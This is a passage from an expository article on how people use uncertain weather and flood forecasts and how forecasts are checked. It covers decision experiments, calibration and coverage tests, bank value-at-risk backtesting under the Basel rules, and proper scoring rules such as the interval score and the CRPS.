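| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 54% | 21% |

Showing students probabilities cut the avoidable cost by about a third, and showing them frequencies did about as well. The last two columns cover only nights close to the threshold, with a 10% to 23% chance of freezing. On those nights, every group erred mainly by applying salt too seldom, and the probability group did so most often. That group did better overall because it wasted less salt and applied it more reliably when freezing was more likely. Students in the group who described a threshold gave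 an average of 31%, almost twice the correct value. Only 2 of the 155 students shown probabilities or frequencies reported weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

LeClerc also raised the average forecast error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F without changing the temperatures forecast. As with the flood wall, a wider spread around the same number gave more reason to take precautions. On nights when salting was right at both error levels, students given probabilities or frequencies salted 72% of the time after the change, up from 64%. The other students noticed that the forecasts were poor and responded by salting less often, 58% of the time, down from 63%.

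These results come from students who received the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the poor forecasts, the format did not significantly affect how well they decided, even after the forecasts improved. Showing probabilities may therefore do little for users who have already lost trust in the forecaster.

### Advice and false alarms

If people don't work out the threshold themselves, a forecaster could tell them when to act. In LeClerc's first experiment, such advice didn't significantly reduce costs, and students followed it for only three nights on average before abandoning it. With the more accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained the arithmetic to some and the long-run benefit to others. Neither explanation reduced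 costs or increased trust, although the advice itself somewhat reduced errors near the threshold.

A third experiment, with 178 students, combined advice with probabilities or frequencies. Students who got either combination had lower costs than students who saw only the temperature, and LeClerc recommends combining them. But no group saw probabilities without advice, so the experiment can't show that the advice helped. A conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that adding recommendations to uncertainty estimates gave no further improvement.

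LeClerc also tested whether false alarms make people ignore warnings, as Olivetti and colleagues assume in their penalties. In this version, 388 students faced a $5,000 penalty, so the right threshold was 20%. The computer advised salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the share of its warnings that proved false fell from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest. Trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer.

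However, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% but adding the probability of freezing to the advice lowered the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, when the lowest possible was $920, and students followed the advice more often. At least for users like these, adding probabilities to warnings is therefore a better way for a warning service to deal with false alarms than warning less often.

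### One extreme night

In LeClerc's rare-event experiment, 294 students played a game in which most nights were ordinary winter nights, but on one night the temperature might fall to 0°F or below, too cold for ordinary salt to work. Students could buy special salt for $2,000 or risk a $12,000 penalty. One group saw only the temperature forecast, another also saw probabilities, and a third saw odds ratios, which compare the odds of extreme cold that night with the odds on a typical winter night. The chance of extreme cold varied between students, and the table shows the share who bought special salt.

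| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature forecast | Temperature only | With probability | With odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6°F | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 5°F | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 3°F | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 2°F | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Overall, 19% of the probability group took protective action, compared with 55% of those who saw only the temperature, probably because 2°F looks dangerously close to zero while an event with a 31% chance seems unlikely. On the other nights, the probability group again made the best decisions.

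With a forecast of 6°F, the roads were almost certain to need ordinary salt anyway, so special salt cost only $1,000 more and was worth buying at any chance above about 8%. LeClerc counts the full $2,000, which is a sixth of $12,000, and therefore considers special salt a mistake at a 10% chance and concludes that odds ratios can make people too cautious. If only the extra $1,000 counts, everyone should have bought special salt, and the probability group did even worse than LeClerc's analysis suggests.

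Each cell of the table had only about 24 students, and each student made this decision once. Still, the gap between the groups is large, and this was the experiment closest to a real warning of a rare disaster. A forecaster could give both the probability and a comparison with the usual risk, but no group in the experiment saw both.

### Reading an interval

An interval is harder to use than a probability of freezing, because it may not end at the threshold that matters. People still seem to use intervals reasonably well. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments that compared temperature forecasts with and without prediction intervals. People given intervals were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes, so people who see a single number may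 imagine more uncertainty than there is. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) reports two further experiments, in which the advantage of intervals extended beyond college students and did not depend on education.

Some of Savelli and Joslyn's participants mistook a drawn interval for the range between the day's high and low temperatures. This was the main misreading, and almost nobody made it when the interval appeared only as text. The pictures had no benefit to offset it.

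Quantile dotplots may work better than plots of intervals. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, review evidence that interval plots often mislead readers and that quantile dotplots improve decisions. A quantile dotplot draws the predictive distribution as stacked dots, each representing the same probability. If 3 of 20 dots lie at or below freezing, the chance of freezing is about 15%.

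In their own experiments, Padilla and colleagues changed the road-salt task into a decision about sending aid to alpaca farmers in Peru before a cold night. People became more cautious when the dots were more spread out, and also when the forecaster expressed low confidence in the forecast. A statement of low confidence would have been useful at Grand Forks, where the forecasters doubted their rating curve.

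#### The ends of an interval as a boundary

People also use intervals to judge forecasters after the event. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km and the other a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Participants were then told that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on their group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the geologist with the wide interval scored 6.1 on average and the one with the narrow interval 3.2.

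Yet the geologists could have agreed completely. A normal distribution with a mean of 5.5 km and a standard deviation of about 2.2 km has almost exactly these two intervals, and the true value should fall outside a 50% interval half the time.

In another experiment, 180 Norwegian students judged a hydrologist who had forecast a rise in lake level of 20 to 60 cm. They gave nearly the same rating whether the lake rose 40, 50 or 60 cm, and a much lower one at 70 cm. Their trust in the hydrologist's future forecasts followed the same pattern. For a colleague who had forecast 40 cm, the ratings fell steadily as the actual rise got further from 40 cm.

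Wording can make people more lenient when the outcome falls outside the forecast range. When a hydrologist said the level "can" rise by an amount that students filled in as 60 cm, the students still judged the statement fairly accurate after a rise of 70 cm. But a forecaster who wants to look right has a reason to issue wide intervals. Before the outcome is known, there may instead be a reason to issue narrow ones. In a similar experiment about lava flows, with no probabilities attached to the intervals, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrower interval was more certain.

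### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out intervals for fear of looking incompetent. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People predicted sports results, other people's preferences or COVID-19 deaths, with money for accuracy. They then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with an interval. (Gaertig and Simmons call these confidence intervals, but most were prediction intervals for future outcomes.)

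The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In most of the studies, participants chose between their own guess and the adviser's, and the interval raised the share choosing the adviser's by about 3 percentage points. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven. In the COVID-19 study, 3,622 people moved 52% of the way toward a model's forecast when it had an interval and 48% when it didn't.

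In the one study that varied the width of the interval, 75% and 95% intervals were equally persuasive. In a baseball study, adding an interval made random advice more persuasive by about as much as it did good advice. These results are reassuring for an honest forecaster, but they also mean that an interval can make a bad forecast more persuasive. The studies measured whether people adopted the best guess, so they don't show that people used the interval to prepare for outcomes far from it.

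*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews some evidence that stating uncertainty doesn't necessarily put audiences off, though the effect varies with the person and the format. The review mostly concerns uncertainty about existing facts, where the evidence was limited.

### Numeracy and experience

Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, tested who benefits from probabilities in three road-salt studies. People who were better with numbers made better decisions with numerical forecasts in all three, but no group was substantially worse off for seeing the numbers. When numeracy was the only predictor, more numerate people did better with every format, so some of their advantage may come from working out what to do rather than from understanding the forecast. Numeracy didn't protect people from the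 boundary effect in Teigen and colleagues' study.

Professional training doesn't guarantee good reasoning about probabilities either. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which 79% of gynecologists wrongly answered a question about a patient's chance of breast cancer. After training in turning probabilities into frequencies, 87% answered correctly. Frequencies may have had no clear advantage in the road-salt task because it needs only one probability, whereas the breast cancer question required combining several.

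People can also learn by playing games. LeClerc describes an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal mathematics education chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel to see whether the year was wet or dry. Their choices improved over several rounds. In *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* (Yiannakoulias and Slavik, 2026), players could buy forecasts of whether crops would succeed. A failed crop cost half of what a successful one earned, so planting was worthwhile when the chance of success was above one in three. Players made mistakes and sometimes paid too much or too little for forecasts, but they roughly understood what the forecasts were worth. The sample was small and not very diverse.

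### From a game to a disaster

Students who played LeClerc's first game well earned $5 to $10. The students knew the exact cost and penalty, made dozens of decisions and saw each result immediately. A family deciding whether to leave before a hurricane may face that choice only a few times, with no clear figure for what it could lose. Higher stakes might make people think harder or act sooner, but fear, neighbors' opinions and the question of where to go also affect the decision.

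LeClerc's experiments also used cost-loss ratios of 17% and 20%, higher than any real ratio on Richardson's list. Students already protected too seldom at 17%, and the games don't show what they would do at 2%. The games are good evidence that ordinary people can use probabilities in frequent decisions with quick feedback, such as salting roads. They are much weaker evidence about evacuations, for which the closest comparison is the single night of extreme cold.

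Surveys after real hurricanes resemble the results for advice. LeClerc cites one in which only 42% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders left before Hurricanes Andrew and Hugo. In another, 33% of respondents in New York City's lowest-lying zone left before Hurricane Sandy. But people may have stayed for many reasons unrelated to how the warning was worded, and these surveys didn't test whether including a probability would have persuaded more of them to leave.

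## Checking whether the intervals contain what they claim

In Gaertig and Simmons' baseball study, adding an interval made even random advice more persuasive, so users can't judge an interval by how convincing it looks. They need a record of past intervals and outcomes, and they need to calculate how much of that record could be luck.

### Counting the misses

The basic check is coverage, the share of past intervals that contained the outcome. If 88 of the last 100 outcomes fell inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 88%.

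It helps to count misses above and below the interval separately. A 90% interval that runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile should miss 5% of the time on each side. Suppose a forecaster gets the spread right but always puts the center half a standard deviation too low. Coverage is then 86%, only slightly below 90%, but 12.6% of outcomes land above the interval and 1.6% below it. Someone deciding how high to build a levee cares about the misses above, which are two and a half times as common as they should be.

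Twenty correct 95% intervals should miss once on average, but by chance they will miss zero times in about 36% of cases and three or more times in about 7.5%. Three misses in twenty are therefore weak evidence against a forecaster, and a perfect score is almost no evidence in favor.

For *n* independent forecasts with true coverage *c*, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). If 95% intervals are correct, their observed coverage will usually be within about 4 percentage points of 95% after 100 forecasts, and within about 1.4 points after 1,000.

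Intervals for extreme events need high levels such as 99%, where misses are so rare that it takes many forecasts to collect enough of them to judge coverage. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell true 99% coverage from 97%, which means three times as many misses as the forecaster claims. The evaluator rejects the forecasts if the misses reach a chosen number, and may reject good forecasts or accept bad ones. Keeping the chance of each error below 10% takes about 310 forecasts, with rejection at six misses. Getting both chances down to about 5% takes about 520 forecasts, with rejection at ten misses. Telling 99% from 98% with the same 5% chances of error takes nearly 1,600.

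A bank that forecasts its losses every trading day collects 520 forecasts in about two years, while a river forecaster who predicts one spring crest a year would need about five centuries to collect as many.

### Histograms of where the outcomes fell

Coverage at one level uses only two quantiles of each forecast, whereas the probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole predictive distribution. The PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the observed value. In the invented Red River distribution, the actual 1997 crest has a PIT of 0.96 if the standard deviation is 3 feet and 0.86 if it is 5 feet.

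If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. The PIT values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. The histogram can be used to check every central interval at once, because an outcome lies inside the 90% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, and inside the 50% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.25 and 0.75.

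The common faults produce recognizable shapes:

- **A U** appears when the forecasts are too narrow. If the standard deviation is half what it should be, 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes, and the rest pile up at the two ends of the histogram.
- **A hump** appears when the forecasts are too wide. If the standard deviation is twice what it should be, 90% intervals contain 99.9% of outcomes, and the PIT values gather in the middle.
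- **A slope** appears when the forecasts are biased. The bars rise to the right if outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, and to the left if they tend to be lower.

*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) uses the U and the hump in this way to diagnose underdispersed and overdispersed forecasts. But a U can also appear when the spread is right and the center is wrong. If the center is one standard deviation too high half the time and one standard deviation too low the other half, the histogram is a U, and 90% intervals contain 74% of outcomes. Widening these forecasts would nearly flatten the histogram without correcting any of their centers.

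For an ensemble, the equivalent is the rank histogram, which shows where the outcome ranks among the members. If a 40-member ensemble is calibrated, the outcome should land in each of the 41 possible places equally often, so it will still exceed the highest member about 2.4% of the time. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, interprets rank histograms the same way as PIT histograms and advises care in choosing the number of bars when there are few forecasts. With 100 forecasts and ten bars, each bar should hold about 10, but counts from 4 to 16 are within normal chance variation. The 12 old Red River outlooks, spread across ten bars, would leave about one crest in each.

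### Checking the probability of passing a threshold

A town behind a flood wall needs to know whether flooding follows about 5% of the forecasts that give it a 5% chance. The usual way to check is with a reliability diagram. The evaluator groups past forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event occurred in each group against that probability. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the event happened less often than forecast, and a user can take the observed frequency as the corrected probability.

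The diagram matters to the town mainly near the town's own cost-loss ratio. But when the forecast probability is low, even a large group of forecasts contains few floods. If 5% is the correct probability for each of 100 forecasts, one to nine floods would be unremarkable.

The diagram also changes with the choice of groups. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) avoids an arbitrary choice by using isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The procedure sorts the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbors whenever the observed frequency drops from one to the next. If floods followed 6 of 20 forecasts of 20% but only 4 of 20 forecasts of 30%, it merges the two groups and estimates a 25% chance of flooding for both.

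The groups used to check coverage have to be chosen using the forecasts, not the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that evaluating only cases with high outcomes can make an ideal forecast look flawed and a deliberately biased one look good.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A forecaster can pass all of these checks on average and still be wrong every time. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) demonstrates this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. For each outcome, the current state of the world is a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. For the Red River, μ might stand for how much snow is on the ground in February.

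The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the historical distribution. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted up or down by 1, tossing a coin each time to choose the direction. The table shows what happens to the level that each forecaster gives a 5% chance of being exceeded.

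| Forecaster | Forecast | True chance of passing the "5%" level | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 5% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2 | 0.04% if μ = −1, 37% if μ = 2 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Half the ideal forecast, half a copy shifted by 1 | 1% after an upward shift, 9% after a downward one | 3.68 |

All three have flat PIT histograms. The unfocused forecaster's 1% and 9% average exactly 5%, although the true chance is never 5%. Sorting the forecasts by the direction of the shift and counting coverage wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes in both groups. Most misses fall above the interval in one group and below it in the other, so the evaluator has to count misses above and below separately within each group.

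A fourth forecaster in the simulation, which Gneiting and colleagues took from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low, and the third's are too wide. Across all the forecasts, the share of outcomes that fall below any stated quantile differs from the stated probability by at most 0.32 percentage points, an error that would take tens of thousands of forecasts to detect.

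The climatological forecaster has a different weakness. It ignores current conditions, as does a Red River forecast based only on past crests. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a climatological forecaster with a perfect weather model and attributes the whole difference to the information each forecast uses.

Statisticians distinguish these cases by the occasions on which a forecast is calibrated. A flat PIT histogram shows only that a forecast is calibrated on average over all occasions. What Gneiting and colleagues call "marginal calibration" is also an average property. It requires the average of all the forecast distributions to match the overall distribution of outcomes. The climatological forecaster passes this test, but so does a forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong every time and therefore predicts a low river in every snowy year. The unfocused forecaster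 fails it, because the average forecast has a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes have a variance of 2.

Auto-calibration is a much stronger requirement. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcome must follow that distribution. The climatological forecaster meets this requirement, but the unfocused one doesn't. Auto-calibration implies both average kinds of calibration, but is hard to check directly because a forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. In practice, evaluators group forecasts by things known in advance, such as season, region or how far ahead the forecast is made. Each division leaves fewer forecasts in every group, and calibration beyond a very high threshold still has to be checked separately.

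#### Fertility forecasts

Coverage can be uneven across populations even when the average is close to the target. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network trained on past birth rates to forecast rates 15 years ahead for 144 countries and territories, starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006. On average, the 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the observations. But they contained every observation in 57% of the populations, and fewer than 80% of the observations in another 6%.

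Some of this unevenness would arise even if the intervals were correct. Each population had at most 45 yearly observations. If these were independent, correct 95% intervals would contain all 45 in only about 10% of populations, and coverage would almost never fall below 80%. But birth rates move slowly, so a forecast that is too high in its sixth year will probably be too high in its seventh. If each of the three 15-year paths were entirely inside or entirely outside its interval, correct intervals would contain all three in 86% of populations, and coverage would be below 80% in the other 14%. The observed figures, 57% and 6%, lie between these extremes, so we can't conclude from them alone that the intervals were wrong for particular countries.

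Errors in a group that forecasters can identify beforehand are better evidence. The United Nations' statistical model, which Ciganda and colleagues ran on the same data, also had close to the right coverage overall. But among populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of observations fell below its 80% intervals, nearly twice the expected 10%. In the last five years of those forecasts, coverage fell to about 63%. A government planning schools in such a country would have had good reason to distrust the lower end of the interval.

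### Misses that come together

Both results depend on how many independent tests the record contains. A regional fall in birth rates can push a dozen neighboring countries out of their intervals in the same year. Ciganda and colleagues point out that their significance tests treat populations as independent, so they may overstate the precision of the comparisons. They give more weight to whether a difference appears for all three starting years.

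There is a rough way to allow for this. If forecasts come in groups of *m*, and misses within a group have correlation ρ, then *n* forecasts carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose a weather service issues 95% intervals for wind in 20 cities during each of 50 storms. That is 1,000 forecasts, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 150. The standard error of the coverage rises from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Overlapping forecasts have the same effect over time. If a forecaster predicts the total rainfall of the next seven days every morning, one surprising storm can cause seven misses.

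### Backtesting at banks

Banks have the most formal system for this kind of check. A bank's value-at-risk is usually the loss that the bank should exceed on 1% of days. Regulators require banks to compare each day's value-at-risk with that day's result, which is called backtesting. A day when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk is an "exception". A correct model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

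The economist Paul Kupiec devised the standard test of the number of exceptions in 1995. If *x* exceptions occur in *n* days and the promised rate is *p*, the test statistic is

−2 ln { [(1 − *p*)^(*n*−*x*) · *p*^*x*] / [(1 − *x*/*n*)^(*n*−*x*) · (*x*/*n*)^*x*] }

The numerator is the probability of the record if the promised rate is true, and the denominator is its probability if the true rate equals the observed one. A test statistic above 3.84 is evidence against the model at the 5% level. Over 250 days with a promised rate of 1%, the statistic exceeds 3.84 if there are no exceptions or at least seven.

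The 3.84 cutoff comes from an approximation for large samples, and 250 days isn't a large sample when the event is this rare. The test rejects a model that has no exceptions in a year, or seven or more. A correct model has none in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects correct models about 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended 5%.

Kupiec's test doesn't account for when the exceptions happen. In 1998 Peter Christoffersen added a test that compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. In a correct model the two are equal. Suppose a bank has five exceptions in 250 days, all in one week. Kupiec's statistic is 1.96, below the limit of 3.84, so the bank passes. Christoffersen's statistic for independence has the same limit but is about 31, so the bank fails. An evaluator can test the rate and the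 timing together by adding the two statistics and comparing the total with 5.99. The independence test compares only consecutive days, so five exceptions on alternate days would produce a statistic of about 0.2 and pass, even though all five fell within two weeks.

#### The Basel zones

Regulators use a simpler scheme from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for bank regulation. It considers only the number of exceptions. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists how often different cut-offs would lead to a wrong verdict over 250 independent days. The table below shows three of these cut-offs.

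| Reject the model at | Rejects a true 99% model | Accepts a 98% model | Accepts a 97% model | Accepts a 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | less than 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No single cut-off keeps all the errors low, so the Basel Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the regulator raises the bank's capital requirement. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the bank faces the largest increase and may lose permission to use its model.

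The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current international standard, raises a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is about 13%. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for normally distributed losses the 99% quantile is about 13% larger than the 98% quantile. If losses had heavier tails, restoring 99% coverage would take a larger increase, about 30% for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

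The standard also tests individual trading desks, with generous limits. A desk must switch to a standard formula if, in a year, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. According to the committee's table, a desk whose 99% figure actually covers only 95% of days would stay within the first limit about half the time.

#### March 2020

All of these probabilities assume that days are independent, an assumption that failed badly during the COVID-19 crash. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) covers nine of the largest US banks, which had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. With correct models, the average would have been about 0.6 over the quarter's roughly 62 trading days.

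The higher multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to capital requirements across the industry. US regulators first froze the multipliers and later disregarded every exception between March 6 and March 27. They reasoned that the exceptions might reflect unusual markets rather than bad models, and that demanding more capital during a crash could make it worse.

To test this, Abboud and colleagues ran several simple models on a portfolio of stocks, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which updated its volatility estimate daily, had 6 exceptions. Models based on the distribution of past returns had 9, and one with old settings and week-old data had 11. Abboud and colleagues concluded that market conditions were the main cause of the exceptions. On one day in mid-March, for example, the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose 24.9 points, while the 99th percentile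 of its daily moves in the 2008 crisis was 7.0.

This is good evidence that the banks were no more careless than anyone else, but it doesn't show that their 99% figures were calibrated, since the comparison models failed too. In normal times, banks' value-at-risk is usually criticized for being too high, and Abboud and colleagues cite earlier research that found it overly conservative both before and after the 2008 crisis. A bank with no exceptions for two and a half years and six in a single month has an exception rate of about 1%, which is what 99% figures should produce. Its figures would still have been too high on almost every ordinary day and far too low in the month when they mattered most. Excluding that month may be sensible policy on capital, but the remaining data test the figures only in calm markets.

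#### The rules in force in December 2026

The older US rule and the new Basel standard use the same thresholds of five and ten exceptions but different multipliers. The US rule that Abboud and colleagues describe uses 3.00 for up to four exceptions, 3.40 for five, and 4.00 for ten or more. It applies these multipliers to value-at-risk and to a stressed version based on the worst period in the data. The new standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, but its backtests still count exceptions to value-at-risk.

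The United States has not yet completed the change. In March 2026, the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, announced proposals to revise the capital rules, including those for market risk. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final version. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, gives December 10 as the date of the vote.

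European Union banks also remain under the older framework until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* adds three years of relief starting on that date, including a multiplier to offset increases in capital, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

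### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecaster could pass these tests by issuing the historical distribution every time. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration, meaning that the narrowest calibrated forecast is best. In their simulation, this favors the ideal forecaster, whose 90% intervals are 3.29 wide, over the climatological forecaster, whose intervals are 4.65 wide. A forecaster who knew half of what determines μ could issue calibrated intervals 4.03 wide, so in this setting sharpness measures how much information a calibrated forecaster has used.

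Without the calibration requirement, a forecaster could win by drawing narrower intervals, and a weak form of calibration doesn't fully prevent this. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives examples of forecasters who are calibrated on average but sharper than the ideal forecaster, in one case with a quarter of the variance. This can happen when the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forecaster alternates between predicting the lower half and the upper half. The average of these forecasts matches the distribution of outcomes, but half the outcomes fall outside the predicted range.

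Auto-calibration rules out such tricks. If outcomes follow each distribution a forecaster issues, the forecast variance is the uncertainty left after using the forecaster's information. On average, it can't be smaller than the uncertainty left after using all the information there is. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that for auto-calibrated forecasts, being sharper is equivalent to being more accurate.

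Real forecasts are rarely auto-calibrated, and when they aren't, the principle may not determine which of two forecasters is better. The unfocused forecaster gives intervals about a fifth narrower than the climatological forecaster's, but its probabilities are always slightly wrong. Choosing between them requires a measure of how much miscalibration a given gain in sharpness is worth.

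## Scoring intervals and distributions

A scoring rule gives each forecast a single penalty, based on the outcome, that reflects both calibration and sharpness. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty is the best by that rule. Under a badly designed rule, forecasters can lower their penalty by reporting something they don't believe.

### Proper and improper scores

Write *S*(*F*, *y*) for the penalty when a forecaster reports the distribution *F* and the outcome is *y*. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome *Y* will follow a distribution *G*. The rule is proper if, for every *F* and *G*,

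E[*S*(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*F*, *Y*)], averaging over outcomes *Y* drawn from *G*

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *F* and *G* are the same. Under a proper rule, forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they report what they believe, and if the rule is strictly proper, any other report has a higher expected penalty.

Coverage alone fails this test. Suppose a contest ranks forecasters by how close the coverage of their 90% intervals comes to 90%. Someone who knows nothing about the river can get exactly 90% coverage by forecasting a crest of 0 to 100 m nine years out of ten and −2 to −1 m in the tenth.

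Forecasters can also game a score that adds a fixed penalty for each miss to the interval's width. Widening the interval by a centimeter adds a centimeter to the score but lowers the expected penalty by the fixed penalty times the probability in that centimeter. The forecaster should therefore stop widening where the probability density falls to 1 divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 4.85 m and a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, this happens at the ends of the 90% interval, as intended. But as the forecaster becomes less certain, the best-scoring interval covers fewer outcomes. It covers only 75% when the standard deviation is 1.0 m and 52% when it is 1.5 m. Above about 1.9 m, the forecaster does best by shrinking the interval to a single point and accepting the penalty every time.

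### From one quantile to the whole distribution

The simplest proper score for the tail judges a single quantile. If the forecaster reports *q* as the quantile at level τ, the quantile score, also called the pinball score, is

QS = τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it is below

The 90% quantile was the best number of tents to stock for the relief agency that loses nine times as much from a missing tent as from a spare one. The quantile score at τ = 0.9 adds 0.9 for each missing tent and 0.1 for each spare one, so it is proportional to the agency's loss.

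A central interval consists of two quantiles. For an interval from *l* to *u* with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *y*) if *y* is below *l*, or + (2/α)(*y* − *u*) if *y* is above *u*

If the outcome falls inside the interval, the interval score is just the interval's width. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each meter by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score. The score is proper for the two ends of the interval because it equals 2/α times the sum of their quantile scores. Many other scores are proper for a central interval, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the interval score is essentially the only one that counts misses above and below equally and stays the same when the forecast and the outcome move by the same amount.

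Some forecasters report several intervals at once, as teams did for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts in the United States. The weighted interval score combines them. With a median *m* and *K* intervals at levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α*_K*, it is

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (α*_k*/2) · IS*_k*] / (*K* + ½)

These weights make it exactly twice the average quantile score over all the reported quantiles.

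For a yes-or-no event, such as the river passing a flood wall, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and what happened:

BS = (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't

In the cost-loss model, suppose users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user protects when *p* exceeds their ratio. Their average expense, as a share of the loss *L*, then exceeds that of users who knew the outcome by half the Brier score.

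The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *x*, then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1(*y* ≤ *x*)]² d*x*

where 1(*y* ≤ *x*) is 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. It also equals twice the quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. The weighted interval score is therefore an approximation to the CRPS, and it improves as forecasters report more intervals. Like the interval score, the CRPS has the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. A third formula is convenient for ensembles: the CRPS is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws.

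The CRPS allows a comparison of the unfocused and climatological forecasters from Gneiting and colleagues' simulation. The average CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.63 for the unfocused forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological forecaster. By this measure, the unfocused forecaster's slight miscalibration does far less harm than the climatological forecaster's lack of information about current conditions.

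The logarithmic score uses only the probability density *f* that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

LogS = −ln *f*(*y*)

For an outcome with separate categories, the score uses a probability instead of a density. It depends only on the probability the forecaster assigned to the category that occurred, and it is infinite if that probability was zero.

### Two forecasts for the flood wall

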